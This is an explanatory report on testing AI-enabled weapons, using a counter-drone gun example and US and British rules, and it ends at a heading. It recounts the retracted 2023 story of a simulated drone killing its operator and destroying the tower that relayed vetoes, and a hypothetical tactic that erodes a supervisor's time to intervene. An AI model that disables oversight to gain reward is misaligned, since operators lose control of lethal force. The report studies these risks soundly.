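# Testing AI-enabled weapons and defence systems for intolerable and unexpected outcomes

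## How weapons are tested and what AI changes

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out what a weapon does before they rely on it. Testing produces data about a system under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against criteria. For example, a test might show that a gun hits eight targets out of ten at one kilometre, and someone then decides whether that is good enough. Testers also look for the conditions in which a weapon might do something it must never do, such as fire on its own side's aircraft. A responsible authority decides which results count as these intolerable outcomes for each system. Unexpected outcomes are a wider group of results that neither designers nor testers predicted, and they can be harmful, harmless or useful.

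An AI-enabled system is a weapon, vehicle or decision aid in which AI, today mostly machine learning, performs at least one function. One example is a gun that guards an air base against small drones. A radar and a camera follow each object that approaches. A classifier, which is software trained on example pictures, labels the object as a drone or as something else, such as a bird or a helicopter. If the label is "drone", the gun opens fire unless the supervising operator stops it. The classifier is new, but most of the machine is old technology, such as barrels, motors and radars, which engineers have long known how to test.

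### From the test range to the field

A weapon normally goes through two rounds of government testing, in addition to any testing by the manufacturer. The first, developmental testing, checks whether the weapon works as designed. Engineers run it under controlled conditions on ranges and test benches. For the gun, they would measure how far away the radar detects a small drone, how often the classifier labels stored pictures correctly and how fast the barrel turns. When something fails, the designers change it and the engineers test again, so this round is also part of developing the weapon.

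Operational testing shows whether ordinary troops can do the job with the weapon in conditions like those of war. Soldiers like those who would be issued the gun now operate it at night and short of sleep, while friendly helicopters come and go and a team of mock enemies tries to fool it. A gun with an excellent classifier can pass the earlier round and still fail here if the operator's screen is so cluttered that nobody can stop a mistaken shot in time. In the United States, an operational test agency plans and runs these trials. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a senior Pentagon official, approves the plans for the largest programmes and for others on an oversight list.

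Live-fire testing, which belongs to the same stage, traditionally covers whether a weapon destroys what it hits and survives being hit. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, extends it to attacks on the AI. Testers must try data poisoning (corrupting the data the model learns from) and evasion (feeding the model inputs designed to cause errors).

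A milestone decision authority, rather than the testers, decides whether troops get the weapon. The testers report to this official, who weighs their results against cost, schedule and need when deciding whether to move a programme from one phase to the next. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses "fielding" to mean making a weapon available for operational use, however it was acquired, so a prototype that a unit takes to war counts as fielded.

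Under the directive, some autonomous weapons need further approval from three officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve the weapon again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. At that stage the three verify, among other things, that the tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that a monitoring regime is in place and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

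The imaginary gun would probably be exempt from the senior review anyway. The Department of Defense exempts autonomous weapons that work under an operator's supervision, engage equipment and not people, and defend a staffed installation against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers. The exemption depends on how the army intends to use the gun, so the gun would stay exempt even if its classifier sometimes mistook a crewed helicopter for a drone, which is just the sort of error a reviewer would worry about. The department must still test the weapon, however it buys it.

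### Machine learning and autonomy

Programmers write the rules in ordinary software, whereas in machine learning the developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong answers. This training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers improve. For the gun's classifier, the examples would be thousands of correctly labelled pictures, a method called supervised learning. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and those parameters generally have no straightforward meaning. No parameter represents "wingspan", for example. Testers can't check the model by reading its rule for what counts as a drone, because nobody wrote one. Older AI, in which people did write the rules, is "just software" from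 a tester's point of view, and the guidebook leaves it aside.

Autonomy is about whether a person or the machine decides to shoot. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if the machine finds, tracks and ranks the candidates. The imaginary gun belongs to a subclass of autonomous weapons that the directive calls operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. People constantly confuse these labels, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats that confusion as a danger in itself because it can lead to oversights in deployment.

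Learning and autonomy can each exist without the other. If the gun follows hand-written rules instead of a classifier (fire at anything under a metre across that flies towards the base faster than 50 kilometres an hour), it is autonomous but involves no learning. If the classifier only labels objects on a screen and a soldier picks the targets, the gun uses learning but isn't autonomous. The difference matters to testers because each removes a separate safeguard. Learning removes the readable rules, and autonomy removes the person who might have caught a mistake. Autonomy also moves some of the responsibility for safety, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes as shifting from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. When the gun has both a classifier and permission to fire, there are no readable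 rules to check, and the only human safeguard is a supervisor with a few seconds to react.

### Why testers cannot test everything

Nobody has ever tested a weapon in every possible condition. Testers of conventional weapons don't need to, because they can test a few well-chosen conditions and predict the results in between. For example, if they fire a gun at 500 metres and at 1,000, they can use ballistics, which describes how a shell flies, to work out what will happen at 750.

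This reasoning requires a theory that predicts how a system will behave between the tested points, and machine learning has no such theory. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Pentagon's developmental test office, makes this argument. Testers can comprehensively test a system with very many possible states only if someone can describe its performance envelope, so that they can interpolate between the points they tried and extrapolate beyond them. A classifier that is right at 500 metres and at 1,000 metres may be wrong at 750, and testers have no equation that would predict the error.

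The Department of Defense concludes in its February 2025 guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and lists five reasons.

Model outputs are unpredictable in practice. With its parameters frozen, the gun's classifier would normally give the same picture the same label every time, but testers can only find out how it will label a new picture by running it. In testing, it might label two hundred gulls correctly and the next one as a drone. Training also involves chance, and the Department of Defense points out in its manual that several training runs on the same data can produce different models.

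Small changes in the input can also produce large changes in the output. A system might classify a gull as a bird, then as a drone when the gull tilts its wings against a low sun and the brightness along one edge shifts slightly.

AI models are also opaque. If the gun fires at the gull, engineers can inspect the millions of numbers that make up the model, but they may never learn whether the bird's shape, the light or the background caused the error. Unless they do, they can't say which other birds the gun might fire at, or whether it might fire at a light aircraft.

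The number of possible tests multiplies with each condition that testers vary. If they vary ten conditions, such as distance, light, rain, speed and background, and allow five settings for each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one trial a minute, day and night, testing them all would take more than eighteen years. Even ten conditions is a simplification, because the classifier receives a whole image. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are meaningless speckle, but nobody has a way to list the ones that matter.

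Finally, the output depends in complex ways on the training data. If the developers photographed all their drones in summer, the model may have learned what a drone looks like against a green background, and its output could change when it snows, even though the code is the same.

The department adds a sixth complication, the speed at which developers alter the system. Strictly speaking, each retraining of the classifier produces a new model, so earlier test results describe the previous one.

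Less of this is probably specific to AI than the list suggests. Large conventional programs are also complex and have more possible inputs than anyone could try. Learned models differ in how little a result for one input reveals about similar inputs. A thousand successful trials of a gun barrel support a claim about barrels in general, but a thousand correct image labels support a claim only about those images and very similar ones. "Very similar" is itself hard to define, because a change too small for a person to notice can change the label.

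The guidebook's remedies are mostly to involve testers sooner and to narrow what they have to test. Test teams join while developers are still choosing data and writing requirements, early enough to reject a requirement that no feasible test programme could check. Formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a component can and cannot do, supplement physical trials. Testers also help to shape the concept of employment, the plan for how troops will use the system. If troops may switch the gun on only in daylight and only over one stretch of coast, testers have far fewer conditions to cover. The test office expects testing to continue after fielding, because the models keep changing.

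### The rules in late 2026

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. Its testing section requires verification and validation, meaning checks that the developers built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. The tests must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" and must show that the weapon functions as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. After later changes, the system must be tested again to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require more testing. These steps should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements, the policy term for force that strikes people or objects the operators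 did not mean to target. The Department of Defense puts no figure on sufficient confidence, and the directive lists setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability as a research priority.

The current text dates from January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed that version as the latest in March. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, and as of early December it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued it. The binding wording can be found through the department's own list of issuances.

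Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out the detailed rules for operational and live-fire testing, including the poisoning and evasion tests. Much of it concerns data. Developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, because developers who know the test examples can fit the model to them, deliberately or not. This independent set shares no items with the others and includes examples unlike anything in the training data. The Department of Defense also requires testers to evaluate the model inside the complete system, together with its operators, and to document unexpected outcomes. Testers must also support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode when it goes wrong.

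The manual leaves a large gap because it does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The department intends to extend the manual to both once test procedures for them mature. For now, it clearly covers the gun's classifier, which is an ordinary supervised model, but not a chatbot-style planning aid at the same base.

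Developmental testers have less formal policy to follow. The guidebooks of February and September 2025 are only advisory, and as of May 2026 the test office's web page still described formally approved policy for developmental testing of AI as "not yet available" and referred readers to the guidebook in the meantime. The September volume covers autonomous military systems that act physically, including those that run on complex hand-written rules. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that recommends targets to staff may therefore fall outside both, even if the staff nearly always accept its recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

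All of these documents are due to change. In NSPM-11 the White House told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to bring their other AI guidance into line with the memorandum and to review it every year. It also gave them 120 days to submit standardised methods for testing national-security AI.

Britain's rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published its binding first part in November 2024. It is broader than the American directive because it covers AI across all of defence, not only weapons. As issued, it requires the main defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams to assess ethical risks and deal with safety and testing throughout a system's life.

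In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons function as anticipated, though the Pentagon's budget request that year proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds. The House version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and the Senate text's prospects were uncertain over the summer.

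The push for speed is strongest for counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a memo of 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". Nothing in Vincent's account suggests that the memo relaxes the duty to test, but it does change the incentives. An official who held the imaginary gun back for another month of trials in snow might have to report that month as a risk, but officials don't seem to have to record the risk of fielding it too soon.

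## What counts as an intolerable outcome

An intolerable outcome is a result that the responsible authority has decided a given system must not produce, or may produce only at a rate below a stated, very low limit. For the counter-drone gun, the obvious candidate is firing at a crewed aircraft. The authority has to decide which outcomes are intolerable before an official can weigh the risk of fielding the gun against the risk of waiting.

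No military standard appears to define "intolerable outcome". Official documents use related terms, such as "unintended engagement", "mishap" and "unacceptable risk", and each has a slightly different meaning. An intolerable outcome differs from these because someone with authority has to declare it. Engineers can't discover it by studying the gun, and two armies could buy the same gun and forbid different outcomes without either being mistaken.

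The authority also has to decide at what point in a chain of events the forbidden outcome begins. If the rule is that the gun must not shoot down a helicopter, a burst that misses the cockpit by a metre doesn't break it, and testers might log a near-disaster as a success. Under a rule that the gun must not fire at a helicopter, the same burst is a failure. The stricter rule is also easier to test, because testers don't have to destroy a helicopter to find out whether the gun would have fired.

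### Failures, hazards and surprises

Engineers say a system fails when it doesn't meet its requirements. The White House memorandum of June 2026 follows this usage, defining reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A jammed barrel is a failure, but a tolerable one if the base has a second gun. A gun can also cause a disaster without failing. Suppose the army requires the gun's classifier to label 99 per cent of objects correctly, and it manages 99.5 per cent. If one of its rare errors is a troop helicopter, the gun fires at the helicopter even though the classifier meets its requirement.

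With learned software, people may not agree on whether a failure has occurred. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, attributes this to the lack of an explicit specification. Testers check ordinary software against an explicit statement of how it should behave, but a learned model has only an implicit specification, which comes from its training data and the objective its developers chose. If nobody wrote down how the classifier should label a helicopter half hidden by smoke, nobody can show that the label "drone" breaks a rule. The army can still decide that the gun must not fire at that helicopter, which is a good reason to write down intolerable outcomes separately from the specification.

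A hazard is a state of the system that, together with bad surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. If the developers trained the gun only on summer photographs of helicopters, it has a hazard from the day it arrives at the base. The loss occurs when a helicopter flies low over snow and the gun fires at it. If the army only ever sends the gun to deserts, the hazard might hurt nobody for twenty years. Safety engineers look for hazards because they can remove them in advance, but first they need to know which losses they are trying to prevent.

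An intolerable outcome needn't be unexpected. The gun's testers know it could fire at a helicopter, but that would still be intolerable. An unexpected outcome may also injure no one, as would be the case if the gun tracked the rising moon for ten minutes every evening. It would still deserve investigation, because the gun might miss a drone while tracking the moon. Conn (2025) points out that the components of such systems depend on one another, so an error, malfunction or unexpected outcome in one can set off others, and that people struggle to trace the cause because the links are often indirect.

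An outcome is an event, while risk is judged beforehand from how bad an event would be and how likely it is. For example, a gun's noise might slightly damage the hearing of everyone who works beside it for ten years. No single shot is an intolerable outcome, but the army may well find the accumulated risk unacceptable.

### The official terms

American policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, centres on unintended engagements, meaning uses of force that harm people or damage objects the operators did not mean to target. The full definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes from the original 2012 version, also includes collateral damage (harm to people and things near the target) beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2023 version keeps the term "unintended engagement".

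Whether an engagement meets the definition depends on what the operators intended, even if the harm is the same. If the gun fires on its own at a farmer's crop-spraying drone, that is an unintended engagement. It arguably isn't one if the supervisor also mistook the drone for an attacker and wanted the gun to shoot it down. The definition also covers only the use of force, so it excludes cases where the gun fails to fire during an attack or swings its barrel into a mechanic.

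The Department of Defense gives one purpose of the directive as minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which implies that it doesn't expect to eliminate them. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023), the ethicist Nathan Wood reads the directive as going further, treating its clause on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" as a requirement. But setting those thresholds is still only a research priority, so testers can't yet hold a weapon to them.

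Safety engineers work with a broader list. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) names nine "top level mishaps":

- unintended or abnormal movement of the system
- inadvertent firing or release of weapons
- firing on unintended targets
- damage to the system from its own weapons
- injury to personnel
- damage to equipment
- damage to the environment
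- loss of the vehicle
- collision

Each entry groups the hazards that could lead to the same result. A programme might file a mislabelled helicopter, a faulty radar and a jammed radio link under "firing on unintended targets". The list comes close to being one of intolerable outcomes, but the department meant the nine entries as a starting point. It expected most systems to have other mishaps of their own and advised managers to consider each entry carefully before adopting it. It also didn't forbid any of the nine, so managers have to consult the Pentagon's general safety standard to find out how much risk of each a programme may accept.

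### Severity and probability in MIL-STD-882

American defence programmes use the standard MIL-STD-882 to manage the danger their equipment poses to people, property and the environment. The figures here come from Edition E, published in 2012. The Pentagon amended that edition in 2023, and a programme should check for a newer one before relying on these figures. The standard defines a mishap as an event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury, damage or loss, so the intended killing of enemy soldiers doesn't count.

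Engineers first grade the worst credible result of each hazard by severity. The standard also has grades for environmental harm, which the table omits.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss | Example for the gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | It shoots down a crewed helicopter |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million | The turning barrel crushes a soldier's hand |
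| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million | A hot casing burns a loader |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 | A loader bruises a knuckle |

They then estimate how probable the mishap is over the life of one item, here one gun. The standard describes levels of probability in words and suggests example figures for them. A matrix combines the severity and probability grades into a level of risk, and the last column of the next table shows that level for catastrophic mishaps.

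| Probability | Meaning | Example figure for the life of one item | Risk if catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| B Probable | Will occur several times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that people can assume it won't occur | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium |
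| F Eliminated | Incapable of occurring | Zero | Eliminated |

The risk level depends heavily on whether the probability is measured per pass or over the gun's service life. Suppose the gun fires at a friendly helicopter once in a million passes. If 40 helicopters fly past each day, there are 14,600 passes a year and 292,000 over a service life of twenty years. The chance that the gun fires at at least one helicopter in that time is about one in four, which puts the mishap in the "frequent" level and makes the risk High. To bring it down to "remote", the designers would have to cut the rate to about one in 290 million passes.

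MIL-STD-882 has no category for outcomes that nobody may accept, although designers can try to move a hazard into "eliminated". A High risk doesn't stop the programme, but the service's acquisition chief has to sign for it. A programme executive officer may accept a Serious risk, and the programme manager anything lower.

The standard also handles software separately, because historical data can't give the probability that a software function will fail. Engineers instead assess how much control the software has over dangerous hardware and how severe the result could be. For a function that controls whether the gun fires, the standard requires its most rigorous treatment: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, followed by in-depth safety testing. Such analysis reveals little about a classifier, because its behaviour depends on its parameters rather than its code, so engineers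 have to rely almost entirely on the testing. Kroll and Berzins list this sort of safety analysis among the procedures that AI complicates.

### Britain's unacceptable region

British doctrine sets a limit on risk through the tolerability-of-risk approach, which the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, developed for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later generalised. It divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, at the top, regulators rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless its operators can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow the activity. Risks in the middle region are tolerable only if the operators reduce them until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the broadly acceptable region, at the bottom, regulators normally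 ask for no further reduction.

As a guide, the Health and Safety Executive set the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It treats risks below about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. The Ministry of Defence also requires that risks to life from its equipment be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

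The same gun looks quite different by this measure. If thirty crews share the 14,600 passes, each crew makes about 490 a year. At one wrong shot in a million passes, and assuming that every wrong shot kills, each crew member runs a risk of roughly 1 in 2,000 a year. That is inside the tolerable region, although MIL-STD-882 rates the risk as High. The two methods don't contradict each other. The American calculation follows one gun for twenty years, and the British one follows one person for a year. (The British limit applies to everything dangerous in the job, however, and flying military helicopters already uses up a good part of it.)

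Neither calculation was designed to decide what a weapon must never do. Annual death rates suit a nuclear plant, where the danger is fairly steady and the regulator cares about each worker. An army might regard the loss of one helicopter carrying thirty soldiers as intolerable, even if each soldier's annual risk was tiny.

British project teams also have a less numerical aid, a discussion card that Principles into Practice made in collaboration with the defence laboratory Dstl. *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended* prompts teams to name the worst thing that could happen. It warns against assuming that lethal autonomous weapons always have the worst outcomes, since a leader who makes a strategic decision on a trusted system's false advice could do far more harm than any single shot. But the card's question leaves out systems that work as intended, which could also cause some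 of the worst outcomes.

### The 2024 model practices

*Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), summarises a white paper in which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts tried to find common ground on testing military AI. They finished it in December 2024 after nearly two years of unofficial, or "track 2", talks. Earlier rounds brought together academics and former officials, and the 22 recommended practices bind no government.

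*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) says that test plans should identify "high risk catastrophic errors" and show how people would prevent, detect and remedy them. It singles out strategic command and control, the systems through which national leaders direct their forces. Test plans must also explain how people will handle errors that nobody anticipated, and teams of mock attackers should look for such errors before deployment. The paper rightly treats catastrophic and unanticipated errors separately, since an error can be either without being the other.

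The experts don't define or quantify "catastrophic". For generative AI in weapon control and critical decision aids, they want errors to stay within "negligible limits", which the testers must specify and assess. Negligible is still above zero, so for these systems at least, the group accepts a very low error rate rather than ruling out errors entirely. The experts also urge states to publish the criteria by which they grade the severity of AI accidents, which would let outsiders compare what different armed forces consider intolerable.

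### What legal review adds

The law also prohibits some weapons and uses, and the responsible authority can't waive those prohibitions. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. If an army plans to use an anti-aircraft gun beside a civilian airport, and the gun can't distinguish military aircraft from airliners well enough, the lawyers can forbid that use regardless of how the army rates the risk.

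Unlawful and intolerable outcomes overlap only partly. When the gun shoots down its own side's helicopter by mistake, that normally doesn't break the law of war, but most armies would put it at the top of their list of intolerable outcomes. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on what the attackers knew and expected. It is unlawful if they aim at civilians, or if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A tester can film the gun firing at an air ambulance, but the film can't show what the commander expected. So lawyers and testers have to translate the legal rule into events that a test can record, such as "fires at an aircraft carrying a red cross".

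Under the model practices, test programmes should let reviewers judge whether a weapon can comply with the law, so lawyers should say what evidence they need before the trials begin. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, warns that ordinary tests of AI models leave out much of this evidence. They show little about how people and AI behave together under time pressure and within a chain of command, or how far operators come to over-rely on the machine. A lawyer who saw only the score of the gun's classifier on stored pictures would not know whether a tired supervisor could stop a bad shot.

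Passing legal review doesn't settle how much risk remains. A CNAS paper on the operational risk of autonomous weapons assumes that they can be used lawfully in some situations, then asks how risky they are compared with semi-autonomous weapons that keep a person in the loop. The remaining risk is also hard to judge because battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces can keep up, a point that *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats as familiar. If a lawyer approves a gun in March, its developers may have retrained the classifier by June.

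### "Never" or "hardly ever"

The definition of an intolerable outcome contains the word "or": the system must not produce the result, or may produce it only below a stated rate. People disagree about which half should govern. The case for an absolute rule runs like this:

1. Some results are so bad that no military benefit makes up for them.
2. An authority that permits such a result at some rate above zero has agreed in advance to a number of them.
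3. Designers work to the target they receive, and stop improving the system once they reach it.
4. The authority should therefore say "never".

Those who prefer a rate start from different premises:

1. Any gun that can fire can fire at the wrong thing.
2. No number of successful trials shows that a result will never occur.
3. A requirement that nobody can check doesn't separate a good gun from a bad one.
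4. The authority should therefore state a rate, and testers should show that the gun stays below it.

The third step in the absolute case is probably the weakest. The authority can require designers to keep reducing the risk below the target, as the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") does. The second step is stronger, but it applies to almost everything an army does. Any army that flies helicopters knows that some will crash, and nobody thinks it has therefore approved the crashes.

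The second premise, however, is true, since testers can't try every condition. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) goes further, claiming that testers of autonomous systems can never try even a representative sample of the possible situations. This is as much a problem for advocates of a rate as for advocates of "never", because estimating a rate requires trials that resemble the conditions of use. If testers can't draw a representative sample, "one in a million passes" is nearly as hard to support as "never", even if they can run enough trials.

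Inspectors can check a requirement that an outcome "never" happen if it is treated as a prohibition on the design instead of a prediction about results. Suppose the helicopters approach the base through a corridor to the south. The army could require a steel stop that keeps the barrel from turning south, whatever label the classifier produces. An inspector could check the stop with a measuring tape, without sampling a million helicopters. MIL-STD-882 uses "eliminated" in this sense, for a mishap that the designers have made incapable of occurring.

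Kroll and Berzins discuss the software version of this idea. If engineers can confine a learned component within fixed bounds, they can claim that anything it does inside those bounds will be safe. But they caution that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may change. The steel stop protects helicopters only if they stay in the corridor. If a pilot with a damaged engine cuts across from the east, the crew's safety depends on the classifier again.

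A sensible authority would therefore write "never" in the requirement for outcomes that the design can physically block, and have inspectors check the block. For outcomes that depend on the classifier's judgement, it would state a rate and the conditions in which that rate applies. Writing "never" for these outcomes might do harm, because officers who read the requirement could believe that the gun never produces them.

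### Three hard cases

Under the definition here, civilian harm that is foreseen and lawful is intolerable only if the authority has ruled it out. For example, an attacking drone crosses a village on its way to the base. The commander knows that debris from a successful shot could injure someone below, judges that this harm wouldn't be excessive compared with what the drone would do to the base, and lets the gun fire. A falling motor breaks a villager's arm. The system worked as expected and the shot was lawful. If the harm also stayed within the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, it wasn't an unintended engagement. The injury would be intolerable if the authority had, say, forbidden shots over the village in daylight. Some readers will find this too lenient, because an authority could leave civilian injuries off its list of intolerable outcomes for convenience, and the definition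 would then protect civilians only to the minimum that the law sets. The omission would still be visible, because the villager's lawyer could ask who approved the list.

A defensive gun that fails to fire raises the opposite problem. If its classifier labels an enemy drone a bird, the drone could reach the barracks and kill twelve soldiers. The enemy would have caused those deaths, but the gun was there to prevent them. This isn't an unintended engagement, and none of the nine top-level mishaps plainly describes it. The 2007 guide leans towards not firing. It advises crews to load or energise weapons as late as possible, and to consider a system unsafe until they have verified otherwise. This advice suits a robot returning from patrol better than a gun that has eight seconds to stop a drone.

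The authority can also list a missed drone as intolerable, but it can't require that neither error ever happens, because no setting brings both to zero. Suppose the gun fires when the classifier is at least 90 per cent confident, and it misses 2 attacking drones in 100 and fires at one helicopter in 100,000. If the engineers raise the threshold to 99 per cent, it fires at only one helicopter in a million but misses 10 drones in 100. Principles into Practice's *Measuring Reliability*, another of the British cards, describes suitable reliability as a balance between operational needs and the consequences of failure, and here either error could kill people. At most bases a missed drone probably belongs among the ordinary performance requirements, since other guns and concrete shelters provide protection if this gun misses. If the gun is the only thing protecting an ammunition store, the authority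 may reasonably call a miss intolerable and either accept more risk to helicopters or move them elsewhere.

The last case is a useful tactic that nobody taught the system. Suppose the developers retrain the gun's fire-control software by trial and reward, and in simulation the gun begins to hold its fire until two drones line up, then hits both with one burst. A tester who treated every surprise as a fault would throw away this improvement. But waiting also uses up time in which the supervisor could have stopped the shot. Even if the tactic brings down more drones, it breaks the rules if the authority has decided that the supervisor must always have three seconds to intervene.

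Some military thinkers want machines to act in ways their designers did not expect. Wood describes two tests that Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College proposed as milestones for autonomous weapons. In one, testers put a robot in a situation for which it is badly equipped and let it explore other ways of fighting. The other tests for justified disobedience, in which a soldier or machine departs from orders to serve a larger aim. Wood considers these abilities valuable as long as the new methods stay within law and ethics, and uses them to examine a story about a drone that went much too far.

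### The drone story of 2023

On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences, but a human operator could veto its attacks. The vetoes kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its makers instructed it not to do that, it destroyed the control tower that relayed the vetoes.

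The simulation never took place. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run one, and the story was retracted within a day. Hamilton said it had been a thought experiment and that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Critics of autonomous weapons replied that the case still showed the need for international law. The story is a useful illustration of how to word a prohibition, though it isn't evidence about any real drone. "Do not kill the operator" ruled out only one way of escaping control. The Air Force's real concern would have been losing the operator's veto, and a rule against that would also have covered destroying the tower.

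If the story had been true, Wood argues, the drone would have failed the directive's review for firing on its operator in testing. One of the main reasons for testing is to find out whether such behaviour is possible. Developers should then fix the fault. If they can't, the military has to decide whether it can reduce the remaining risk enough or should scrap the project. Wood fears that if the public calls for a halt to development whenever testers find a fault, companies will learn to find fewer faults or to hide them, and soldiers will get worse weapons.

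The argument about incentives is convincing, and one can accept it while still taking the behaviour itself seriously. Wood accepts that some failures are intolerable, above all in weapons already in the field. But the argument depends on testers finding the behaviour before the enemy or the crew does, and in Wood's main example they didn't. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line, taking down navigation, fuel systems and some communications. The aircraft made it home, and engineers soon fixed the software. Wood uses the episode to ask what a manufacturer might do if it knew of such a fault and feared bad publicity. But the F-22 had already been in service for more than a year, and pilots discovered the fault over an ocean. The testers could have listed "loses navigation far from land" among the dangers and searched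 for anything that might cause it, even if they could hardly have been expected to list "crosses the date line".

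## Writing the list for one particular system

The same error can be disastrous in one system and minor in another, so the responsible authority has to write a separate list of intolerable outcomes for each system. Suppose three systems share a classifier that labels aircraft as military or civilian. A missile defence system uses the labels to decide what to intercept. A loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, uses them to pick out enemy aircraft parked on an airfield. A chatbot-style planning aid for staff officers turns them into sentences such as "four bombers at the northern airfield".

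| System | It labels a civilian aircraft "military" | It labels a military aircraft "civilian" |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | An interceptor destroys an airliner in flight | A bomber reaches a city |
| Loitering munition | The munition dives into a parked airliner | The munition circles until it finds another target or runs out of power |
| Planning aid | An officer may approve a raid on a civilian airport, but has hours to check | The plan leaves out a threat, and crews fly into it |

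A missed target may be the worst outcome for missile defence, but it is an ordinary failure for the munition. The planning aid harms nobody until an officer acts on its text, so its list would mostly cover false statements that nobody notices.

Even within missile defence, the dangers vary with the system's job. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School study, works through several scenarios. For a ship defending itself, it traces two hazards, missing an attack and attacking something harmless, to problems with the training data. In the ballistic missile scenario, the trouble starts when crews don't trust the AI's advice.

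### The example gun

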